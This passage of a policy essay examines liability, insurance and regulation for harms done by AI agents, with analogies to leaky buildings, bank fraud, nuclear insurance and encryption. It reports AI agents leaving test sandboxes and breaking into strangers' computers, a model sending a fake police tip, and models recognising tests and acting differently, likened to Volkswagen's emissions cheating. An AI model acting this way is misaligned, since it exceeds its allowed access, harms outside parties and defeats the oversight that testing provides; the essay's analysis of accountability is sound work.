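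However, the insurance has to be available. Weil believed in 2024 that policies tended to top out at around $10 billion. If the firm in the example had to buy that much cover, the precaution would cut its premium by $10 million a year, still less than the precaution's $20 million cost. Requiring the full $50 billion would amount to a ban unless insurers could offer far more cover than they did then.

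### What insurers cover in 2025 and 2026

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far. Insurers call cover "silent" when the policy neither names AI nor excludes it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) states that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents falls under such policies, mainly those for cyber incidents, professional liability and general liability, and that insurers have not priced it. Silent cover may compensate victims, but a company with a reckless agent pays the same premium as one with a careful agent. This is close to Shavell's case in which the insurer cannot observe precautions.

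Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. An exclusion gives the company a reason to take care again, because it has to pay for the harm itself, but victims can then be compensated only if the company has the money. Some policies now cover AI explicitly, though Trout and colleagues describe this market as early and inconsistent. They think cover worth billions of dollars per company is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

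The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if this market grows. But much of the report's evidence is discouraging for insurers. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in a separate survey only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Because agents improve so quickly, past claims are also a poor guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues recommend testing agents directly, much as cyber insurers can use simulated attacks.

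Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, but more than 80% of AI deployments rely on three model providers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the losses would all come from a single fault in a shared model, the insurer instead has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion. The average yearly payout is the same, but paying $1 billion at once might bankrupt the insurer. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model provider from coverage for now, which would leave businesses to recover those losses from the provider if they can.

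For the largest risks, such as loss of control or the collapse of critical infrastructure, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, which could give each a financial reason to watch the others' safety. They also suggest a government backstop, in which the state pays for losses above some limit. If the state provided the backstop for free, victims of a $50 billion harm would receive more money, but the firm with $5 billion to lose would still save only $5 million by taking the precaution.

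## Who answers in law for harm done by an AI agent

The economic case for liability assumes that victims can win their lawsuits. That is uncertain for the kind of harm that made news in 2026, when agents broke into strangers' computers although nobody had told them to.

Suppose a developer supplies a model to a security company, which uses it to build an agent that looks for flaws in software. A bank uses the agent to test a copy of its own payment system inside the security company's sandbox. The agent gets stuck, leaves the sandbox, and breaks into a software supplier's computers to look for the answer. It copies customer records and deletes some files, and the supplier spends $400,000 on investigators and repairs. The supplier has no contract with any of the three companies, so it needs a legal claim that doesn't depend on one.

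In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built the models, ran the test and set the task, so the victim had one obvious company to pursue. Anthropic's four incidents happened in environments that Irregular had built, so they are closer to this example.

### Intent under the hacking law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Prosecutors enforce it, and victims can sue under it for compensation. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from an American law firm, lists investigation costs, repairs and lost business among the losses a victim might recover. The supplier's $400,000 loss is therefore of a kind that it might recover.

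The difficulty is proving intent. The CFAA generally applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally, and everyone in this case meant only to test the bank's software. Alston & Bird distinguishes three situations:

- A user orders the agent to break in. The agent is then just a tool, and the user's intent is enough.
- A user gives a vague order to an agent with known hacking skills. A court might ask whether a break-in was so foreseeable that giving the order amounted to knowing participation.
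- The agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated. Intent is then much harder to prove.

The supplier's case looks like the last of these, unless it can find earlier warnings. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. Evidence that a company ignored alerts or switched off safeguards would also help the supplier. A plaintiff's lawyer would look for records like the June 27 alert, after which OpenAI's test continued.

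One provision of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company might meet this recklessness standard if it gives a highly capable model hacking tasks, turns off its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the internet.

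This argument seems to have a gap. "Recklessly" applies to the damage, but the access still has to be intentional, and nobody at the security company meant to access the supplier's computers.

Cohen and colleagues cite two older cases in support. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court found that car owners had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused damage that Porsche had not intended. But Morris and Porsche both deliberately sent software into other people's machines, even though they did not intend the damage, whereas the security company was trying to keep its agent contained.

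Civil suits under the CFAA also cannot be based on negligent software design. This weakens the supplier's claim against the developer most, since any mistake by the developer was probably in the model's design.

Courts have begun to apply the law to agents in civil cases. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser used customers' passwords, with their consent, to shop in their Amazon accounts. A court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and issued an injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Alston & Bird infers that courts may examine the conduct of the companies behind an agent, without requiring that a person directed each act. But Amazon says it had told Perplexity to stop, whereas the supplier had no chance to tell anyone to stop.

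In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order makes prosecutions more likely but does not change what prosecutors have to prove. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August, no court had decided how to measure intent when the intruder is an AI system.

### Fault and causation

A negligence claim does not require intent, but the supplier would have to show that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, although the deleted files might help the supplier avoid that outcome.

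Much would depend on how the agent got out. An internet connection left open by mistake would be easy to recognise as a fault and as the cause of the break-in, but if the agent used a flaw that nobody knew about, the supplier would have little to identify as a fault.

| Defendant | The supplier's best argument | Where the proof may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It knew that the model could hack and supplied it with weak safeguards | It did not choose the task or build the sandbox |
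| Security company (the deploying business) | It built the sandbox and ran the agent | It may have taken every known precaution |
| Bank (the user) | It set the task and stood to benefit | It could hardly foresee or control what the agent did |

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* why each defendant has a plausible defence. A developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The business that adapts the model knows more about how it will be used but less about its weaknesses. Users know their own plans but may know nothing about the problems the other two have found. Several reasonable choices can combine to cause harm, so the supplier might be unable to prove that anyone was negligent.

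Alston & Bird reports that under a recent California law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system generally can't avoid liability solely because the system acted autonomously. This gives the supplier only limited help, because the security company can still argue that it took reasonable care and that nobody could have foreseen the break-in.

The supplier also needs evidence that the defendants hold. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to weaken a safeguard before they make it, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. Reed and colleagues point out that companies also have an incentive to monitor less, since thorough monitoring produces evidence that they knew of a problem and a company that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. The doctrine of willful blindness partly addresses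 this, but the plaintiff has to show that the company deliberately avoided the knowledge, and it may have just been saving money.

### Treating the agent's act as the company's

The supplier would have a much easier case if a court treated the agent's actions as the security company's own. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, much as it treats human employees. A company that had to pay for its employees' mistakes but could blame its software for the same mistakes would have a reason to replace the employees with software.

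Two rulings support Schneier. Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount, and the airline refused to honour it, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal sided with the passenger. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

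The German ruling could be expensive for Google if it holds. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes, and calculates that more than five trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 faulty summaries every second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Most mistakes are also harmless, but even a small fraction of that number would mean many possible claims.

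Air Canada and Google had each chosen to address the public through an AI system, so it was natural to treat the system's words as the company's. Neither ruling settles who is legally responsible for a break-in that no company wanted. Employers are usually responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. But a court might decide that a human tester who hacked a stranger's computers had acted outside the job. Reed and colleagues also say that legal responsibility for the acts of an agent, or the failure of a machine, depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the company took.

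A court would also have to decide whether the agent's act was a legal wrong, because whether an act counts as hacking depends partly on what the hacker knew and intended. One method is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* warns that judges and jurors might struggle with this, because agents can do things that would be very hard for a person. About 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). It isn't obvious which of them a court should compare to a human hacker, or whether one agent's knowledge counts against the rest. Mythos 5 raises a different problem because it kept concluding that its target was a simulation, and a person who sincerely believed that would have a good defence.

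The preferred approach in the institute's essay is to give agents legal duties of their own, which would let a court judge an agent's conduct directly. But an agent has no money, so a person or company would still have to pay the supplier.

### The White House's preference for liability

These uncertainties matter more because the Trump administration wants to rely on liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability laws work better than new rules. In September Bessent told Congress that nothing would ensure safety better than holding AI companies liable for their products. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this policy to cause disputes over who pays.

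The policy works only if existing law makes somebody liable. Weil told Bloomberg that under current law, an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anybody being liable. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. On December 2, Rossini (2026) wrote in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remained, especially for companies that develop models.

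If Weil is right, the administration can't simply choose liability over new rules, because Congress or the states would have to pass laws to create that liability. The German and Canadian rulings suggest that judges can fill some gaps, but a developer deciding this year how much to spend on precautions can't wait for the courts to do so.

The White House has also made demands of AI companies. On October 9, its new Super Intelligence Force told them to report incidents involving their models and to repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The force warned that it would not tolerate late notice, inadequate repairs or a failure to take responsibility.

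Prompt reporting would help the supplier, which may not know whose agent broke in, or even that there was a break-in. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed anything. But the demand for prompt reports doesn't give the supplier a right to sue. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, had told a Senate hearing on September 30 that the law did not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or a hostile group exploits them.

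### Two bills in Congress

At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for new AI regulations, a position that put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced a bill on hacking by agents, as Graham (2026) reported on October 1 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

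| | AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | CLAIM Act (Trahan) |
|---|---|---|
| Who would be liable | Operators and developers of AI agents | Developers |
| For what | Damage or loss from hacking | Harm that their agents cause |
| Standard for developers | Liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack | Liable even if they took reasonable care |
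| Standard for operators | Liable if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss | None, as the draft is aimed at developers |
| Kind of liability | Criminal and civil | Civil |
| Stage | Introduced in the Senate | Draft for discussion |

Neither proposal had become law by early December.

The Hawley-Murphy bill would amend the CFAA to deal with the missing intent. In the supplier's case, the developer certainly knew its model could hack, so the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. That test is close to negligence, and the supplier would have the usual difficulty naming a precaution the developer should have taken. But the penalties would be much heavier than in a negligence suit. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

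The standard for operators is harder to meet. The security company did not know that the agent would break out, so it would probably escape liability as an operator, although it built the sandbox and was best placed to seal it. A prosecutor might argue that the company was also a developer, because it built the agent on someone else's model. The bill's effect could therefore depend heavily on who counts as a developer. According to 葉, the operators' standard also describes the agent as acting recklessly, so a court might still have to judge an AI system's state of mind.

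Under Trahan's draft, the supplier would not have to prove that anyone was careless, but it would still have to prove that the developer's model did the damage. The developer might have to pay for a mistake that the security company made in its sandbox. Economists would defend this by arguing that strict liability makes a company consider how widely it offers a model, as well as how carefully. The developer could also require the security company by contract to repay it, which would give both a reason to take care.

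A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, would instead void such contracts for developers of frontier models, so that the developer bears the cost of an accident. This would protect small customers from a powerful supplier, but it may leave a careless security company with too little at stake unless the victim sues it separately, which the bill would allow. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury, which would help when a break-in goes unnoticed for months, as in Anthropic's January case.

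Other proposals would make smaller changes to existing doctrines. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that developers could face claims for defective design or failure to warn, as well as strict liability. A business that deployed the system could be liable for misusing it or modifying it without permission, but it could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent, and so able to pay the victim.

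In the Senate Judiciary Committee's text, the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who builds a product for their own commercial use. This might cover models that a company tests or uses internally and never sells, which matters because most of the serious incidents of 2026 happened before release.

A draft Senate bill from March 2026 would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Because the duty covers only foreseeable harm, the supplier's liability would be roughly the same as under negligence law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combines a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models. The September draft would also override state AI laws, which could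 include California's limit on using an AI's autonomy as a defense.

### The European directives

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove their claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. Victims would still have had to prove the fault itself. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

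The incidents of 2026 have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names three members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, who have pointed to gaps in the law. They worry that people and businesses are not fully protected when a large company's experiment causes harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president responsible for technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

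Virkkunen can point out that since August 2 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them, and that the Commission is looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. But a fine doesn't compensate the victim, so her answer deals better with prevention than with who pays the supplier's $400,000.

The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive. As adopted in 2024, the new version applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of fault. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them.

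This would solve several of the supplier's problems if the supplier could claim under the directive, but only individuals can, and the directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for work. A person whose private files the agent had destroyed might have a claim, though perhaps not if the agent ran on a research model that its developer had never put on the market. The directive is much better suited to faulty consumer agents than to cases where one company's agent breaks into another company's systems.

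### Outcome duties and care duties

European data protection law goes further in one respect, because it largely prevents a company from defending itself by saying that its AI acted alone. Reed and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of regulatory duty. Under an outcome duty, a company must achieve a result, and in theory the reason for any failure is irrelevant. Under a care duty, it must only use reasonable care and skill. Online platforms, for example, must identify and reduce the risk that users see illegal content, but they aren't automatically in breach if someone does.

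Under a duty of care, a company can accept that its agent did harm but argue that it tested the agent properly, set sensible limits and could not have foreseen what the agent would do. This argument gets stronger as agents become more unpredictable, unless a regulator or court decides that using such an unpredictable agent was itself careless.

Outcome duties leave no such room in principle. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, called the "controller", must comply with the regulation's principles and be able to demonstrate that it has. Reed and colleagues reason that a controller who lets an agent make those decisions has already decided how to process the data by choosing the agent, so the agent's choices count as the controller's.

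The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and the resulting debt collection did serious long-term damage. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, and blamed a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output is responsible for it. Regulators in France, the UK, Italy and Greece likewise held Clearview AI responsible when its software automatically collected more than three billion images of faces.

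These systems were much simpler than the agents of 2026, and they mostly did what their owners had set them up to do. The cases are good evidence that regulators dislike the plea, but weaker evidence of how they would treat an agent that leaves its sandbox and collects data nobody asked for.

In practice, outcome duties are also less strict than they look. Regulators publish guidance, and a company that follows it may only have to fix the problem for the future. Regulators also expect companies to manage risk through internal controls, which can reduce failures but can't prevent them all, so a heavy penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. Reed and colleagues call this standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less strict than an absolute duty. So even if a company can't use the agent's autonomy to deny a breach, it might still use it to argue for a small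 fine.

UK financial regulation also imposes outcome duties on firms and, personally, on some of their senior staff. The regulator's earlier statements suggested it was unlikely to accept AI autonomy as a defence, but a 2026 review left the question to future reform of liability.

The main objection to outcome duties is that they can make a company answer for risks it cannot understand or control. A bank that uses an agent didn't train the model, and the developer may keep what it knows confidential. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulators to involve the whole supply chain, while the company using the agent remains primarily responsible. The objection is weaker when the company could have avoided the risk by not using the agent or by giving it less to do. Reed and colleagues conclude that a company must use technical means to stop an agent from making decisions outside the expected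 range, and that a policy of reviewing its decisions afterwards isn't enough. An outcome duty can therefore lead a company to limit an agent's access, because this is one of the few precautions it can take without understanding the model.

If European law covered the customer records that the agent copied from the supplier, a regulator could apply this reasoning to whoever decided to use the agent. The security company could not avoid responsibility by arguing that it never wanted the records. But the duty covers only personal data, so the supplier would still need to prove fault to recover the cost of its repairs.

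## What other technologies show about outcome rules, access limits and resilience

The choice between requiring care and requiring a result is much older than AI. Governments have faced it with buildings, cars, bank cards and nuclear reactors, and some of their decisions have had decades to succeed or fail. None of these technologies is much like an AI agent, so each case is useful only where the technology and an agent share features.

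### Rules on means, management and results

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the law professor Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer sort rules by whether the government intervenes when a firm plans its work, when the firm does the work, or when the work affects other people.

| What the rule prescribes | Example outside AI | Comparable rule for AI | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
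| Means | A factory must fit a certain filter | Test sandboxes must have no internet connection | Firms are alike, so one measure works for most of them |
| Management | A food plant must work out where contamination could occur and monitor those points | A developer must assess a model's risks before using it internally | Firms differ, and the government cannot easily measure results |
| Results | A factory may emit only so much of a pollutant | A company must pay for the damage its agent does | The government can measure the result |

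A mandatory access limit is a rule on means. People who would rather control outcomes usually mean rules on results, and by Coglianese and Lazer's test their case depends on whether those results can be measured. An agent's spending is easy to measure, but its contribution to the risk of a catastrophe is not. Rules on management are better suited to cases like this, where results are hard to measure and companies use agents in very different ways. Amodei's proposed risk assessments are mostly rules of this kind. Their weakness is that a company can produce an excellent plan and then ignore it.

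The measurement also has to come early enough to limit the damage. A chimney meter shows within hours that a factory has broken its emissions limit, and the factory can stop before it does much harm. A rule against causing a nuclear meltdown is equally clear about the result, but no one can measure a breach in time for the rule to be much use.

Regulators sometimes get around this by testing a product before sale, for example by crashing new cars into walls. The test has to resemble real use, and the product must not behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers had found the discrepancy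 by measuring the cars' emissions during normal driving.

AI developers have a similar problem with models that treat a situation as a test and act accordingly. Volkswagen's engineers had to design the deception, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In both cases the remedy is to measure behaviour in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

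New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced detailed building rules with a national code that mostly specified the results buildings had to achieve. For example, roofs and outer walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Builders could use any method that the local council, or a private certifier competing with the council, would accept. Supporters expected this to lower costs and encourage new methods.

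It did encourage new methods. In the 1990s many builders used smooth sheet cladding that looked like plaster, often with no eaves to shelter it. Water got in through cracks and joints and could not easily get out. From 1998 the officially approved methods also allowed untreated timber frames, which rot quickly when wet. A house could look sound for years while its frame decayed. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion, or roughly NZ$270,000 a home.

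The code required the right result, but in practice nobody measured it until owners opened up their walls. By then it was often too late to make the responsible people pay. Many developers had set up a separate company for each project and wound it up after selling the homes, so owners could not collect damages from them. Private certifiers lost their insurance. Councils could not be wound up in the same way, so they paid a large share of the compensation. A ten-year limit on claims left some owners with no one to sue.

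In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May put much of the blame for the crisis on weak accountability. New Zealand had given builders more freedom over methods without ensuring that someone would be held responsible for the results.

The results-based code was probably not the only cause. Vancouver and the surrounding region had a very similar crisis with leaky apartment buildings under a more prescriptive code. The untreated timber was also an approved method, so officials had got a rule about methods wrong.

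The resemblance to AI is fairly close for slow, hidden harms. A customer can't inspect a model, just as a home buyer couldn't inspect the inside of a wall, and a small company that sells agents may no longer exist when the damage appears. If New Zealand is a guide, an outcome rule for such companies needs insurance or some other guarantee of payment from the start. The resemblance is weaker for harm to outsiders. The owner of a rotting house eventually notices the damage, but someone whose records an agent leaked may never find out.

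### Who pays for bank fraud

Bank fraud is a better case for outcome rules, because it happens often and the losses are in money. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson compared how countries dealt with disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States, a bank had to refund the customer unless it could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible.

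Anderson reports that banks in those three European countries became careless and that epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud, and they spent less on security but used the money more effectively. A bank has more reason to find out which precautions work when it must pay for fraud than when it can blame its customers and mainly needs to look secure.

The burden of proof also affected what evidence came out. A British court convicted a police officer of attempted fraud after the officer complained to a bank about six withdrawals. A higher court overturned the conviction in 1996, after the bank had refused to let a defence expert examine its systems. The bank held the only good evidence of what had happened, and it benefited from keeping that evidence private.

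Anderson's comparison covers only a few countries, and their banks differed in other ways. But the effect is in the direction Shavell's theory predicts, and tests of the theory on security spending are rare.

The lesson applies quite well to shopping agents. If cardholders bear the loss whenever an agent buys a useless ticket, the companies that run the agents are in the same position as the British banks. They also hold the records of how the agent interpreted the request. They would have a reason to keep good records if they had to refund the customer unless they could show that the agent did what it was asked. However, a bank controlled nearly the whole system behind its cash machines, while a model developer, an agent company, a shop and a card network may each control part of a purchase. A rule that puts the loss on one of them works best if that company can influence the others.

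The lesson carries over badly to catastrophes, since American banks had thousands of disputes a year to learn from.

### Capped liability for nuclear accidents

The nuclear industry is the usual example of liability for rare disasters. In the 1950s, insurers would provide only $60 million of coverage for an American reactor, and companies did not want to build reactors if an accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability and promised $500 million of government money on top of the private insurance.

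The industry has since taken over the government's share. As of 2024, each reactor site carried $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's roughly 95 reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With a surcharge for legal costs, this comes to roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further action if damages exceed the cap. For serious accidents, operators must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not need to prove carelessness.

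The Act gives victims much more than they could expect from a bankrupt company, but it does less for prevention. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about 21.5 trillion yen, or around $190 billion. An American accident on that scale would cost about twelve times the cap. The operator at fault would owe the same contribution per reactor as operators that had done nothing wrong. It still has good reasons to avoid an accident, because it would lose its plant and probably its business, but those reasons have little to do with the damage to its neighbours. The main protection for those neighbours is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects the reactors.

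The shared contribution does give operators a useful incentive to monitor each other's safety, because they all stand to lose money if the worst operator has an accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose ratings the operators' mutual insurer takes into account. Trout and colleagues hope for something similar from a mutual insurer for AI developers.

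In nuclear power, as in frontier AI, a few large companies create a small chance of enormous harm, and insurers will cover only part of it. But reactors are on a fixed list and do not move, and a radiation release is easy to detect and trace. The liability cap has also had only a mild test, since insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, far below the limit. A government that capped AI companies' liability in return for compulsory insurance would be copying an arrangement that depends on a powerful regulator and has not yet been tested by a disaster.

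### Uranium and encryption

Access limits have had a notable success, with nuclear weapons, and a notable failure. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today. Controls on nuclear material deserve only part of the credit, because alliances and diplomacy also helped. The controls also had a great physical advantage, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and which inspectors can count.

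The knowledge was much harder to contain. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold uranium centrifuge designs to several countries, but the buyers still needed years of industrial work, and some gave up.

The US government tried to limit access to strong encryption in the 1990s, although encryption required no physical material that it could control. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount the episode in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their communications from the police. They restricted exports, proposed guaranteed government access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the code of one encryption method on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually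 ended most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The restrictions, which lasted less than a decade, also left a security hazard behind. Companies had built deliberately weak encryption into their software so that they could export it. In 2015, fifteen years after the restrictions ended, researchers found that many websites still supported the weak version and that an attacker could make a visitor's browser use it.

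The specialised chips that Barnett's proposed treaty relies on are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium, while a finished model is more like encryption software because it is easy to copy. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, however, so a copied model is a little harder to use than copied encryption software was in the 1990s.

Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise AI's similarity to encryption. They note that the core techniques for building AI are well known and argue that adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months. They consider export controls on chips modest and defensible, but think the controls do little to stop dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available.

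The encryption case also has a limit as a comparison, because encryption mostly protects people, and so nearly everyone was better off once the controls had failed. A model that finds software flaws can be used to protect or attack, so it is not obvious that its spread would turn out as well.

### Three places to interrupt an attack

If a dangerous capability is likely to spread in any case, people can still reduce the damage it does. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe how. They picture harm as a chain in which somebody develops a capability, it becomes available to others, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Safety training, filters and release decisions act on the first two links. Adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three:

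- Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive.
- Defence makes it less likely that dangerous use leads to the initial harm.
- Remedy reduces the further damage once the initial harm has happened.

The paper compares this to climate policy, in which some measures cut emissions and adaptation measures, such as sea walls, reduce the harm from warming that happens anyway. It argues that adaptation to AI will matter more over time because the price of AI is falling. Training OpenAI's early model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A government can supervise a handful of developers, but supervising everyone who can afford to match an earlier frontier model would be impractical and intrusive.

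One of their examples is a small terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. For avoidance, states could agree to help each other track and prosecute such groups, and could get better at detecting intruders before they strike. For defence, grid operators could use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, and share warnings about attacks. If an attack succeeds, remedy would include backup power for hospitals, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid, and compensation that spreads the cost beyond the victims.

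Suppose that without avoidance, defence or backup systems there would be 100 attacks a year, half would succeed, and each success would do $10 million of damage, totalling $500 million. Avoidance cuts the attacks to 80. Defence cuts the success rate to a quarter, so 20 succeed. Backup systems cut the damage from each to $4 million. Together they reduce the total by 84%, to $80 million, although none of the three would reduce it by more than 60% by itself.

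The sum assumes that the measures fail independently. If all the hospitals buy their backup systems from the same supplier, and the attackers find a flaw in those systems, the backups might all fail on the same day.

Bernardi and colleagues count punishment as avoidance because it deters dangerous use, so outcome accountability and resilience overlap. A lawsuit will do little to deter a terrorist group, but an electricity company might invest in backups if it had to pay for a blackout.

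The scheme also includes access limits. Keeping users and AI systems away from resources they would need can help avoid dangerous use, and a company can defend itself by giving very few employees access to its most sensitive files. Bernardi and colleagues also want developers to release models in stages to give everyone else time to adapt. The paper is meant for generating ideas and includes no claims about how well its suggested measures would work.

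### Nonproliferation against resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan go further and argue that resilience should usually come first. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the risks of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons may justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies can release.

They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people in anticipation of harm, burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Such an intervention may still be justified, but it needs stronger reasons.

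Kapoor and Narayanan object to nonproliferation mainly because it is brittle. It relies on one chokepoint, so a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it everywhere at once, leaving a society that had counted on it with few other defences. Until then, the government would have to keep adding restrictions, because each improvement in public models would bring dangerous capabilities within reach of more people. It might start with export controls, then license releases, then restrict open-weight models. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop.

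Resilience spreads defences across many places, so that if one fails, the others still work. When self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars of damage on the early internet, software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, tested them automatically, and paid people to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. During the transition, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that more government action on security might have prevented some of this disruption.

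They also point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have been "superhuman" for years and free to download. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. The argument is a useful corrective, but the older tools mostly showed that a program could go wrong, and a skilled person then had to work out whether an attacker could use the fault. Models in 2026 can often do that part as well, which removes a bottleneck that used to slow attackers.

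For biological weapons, the essay suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures limit access to the materials an attacker needs, however the attacker got the information, and they rely on a physical bottleneck that AI models lack. Supporters of nonproliferation and supporters of resilience therefore disagree partly about where to limit access.

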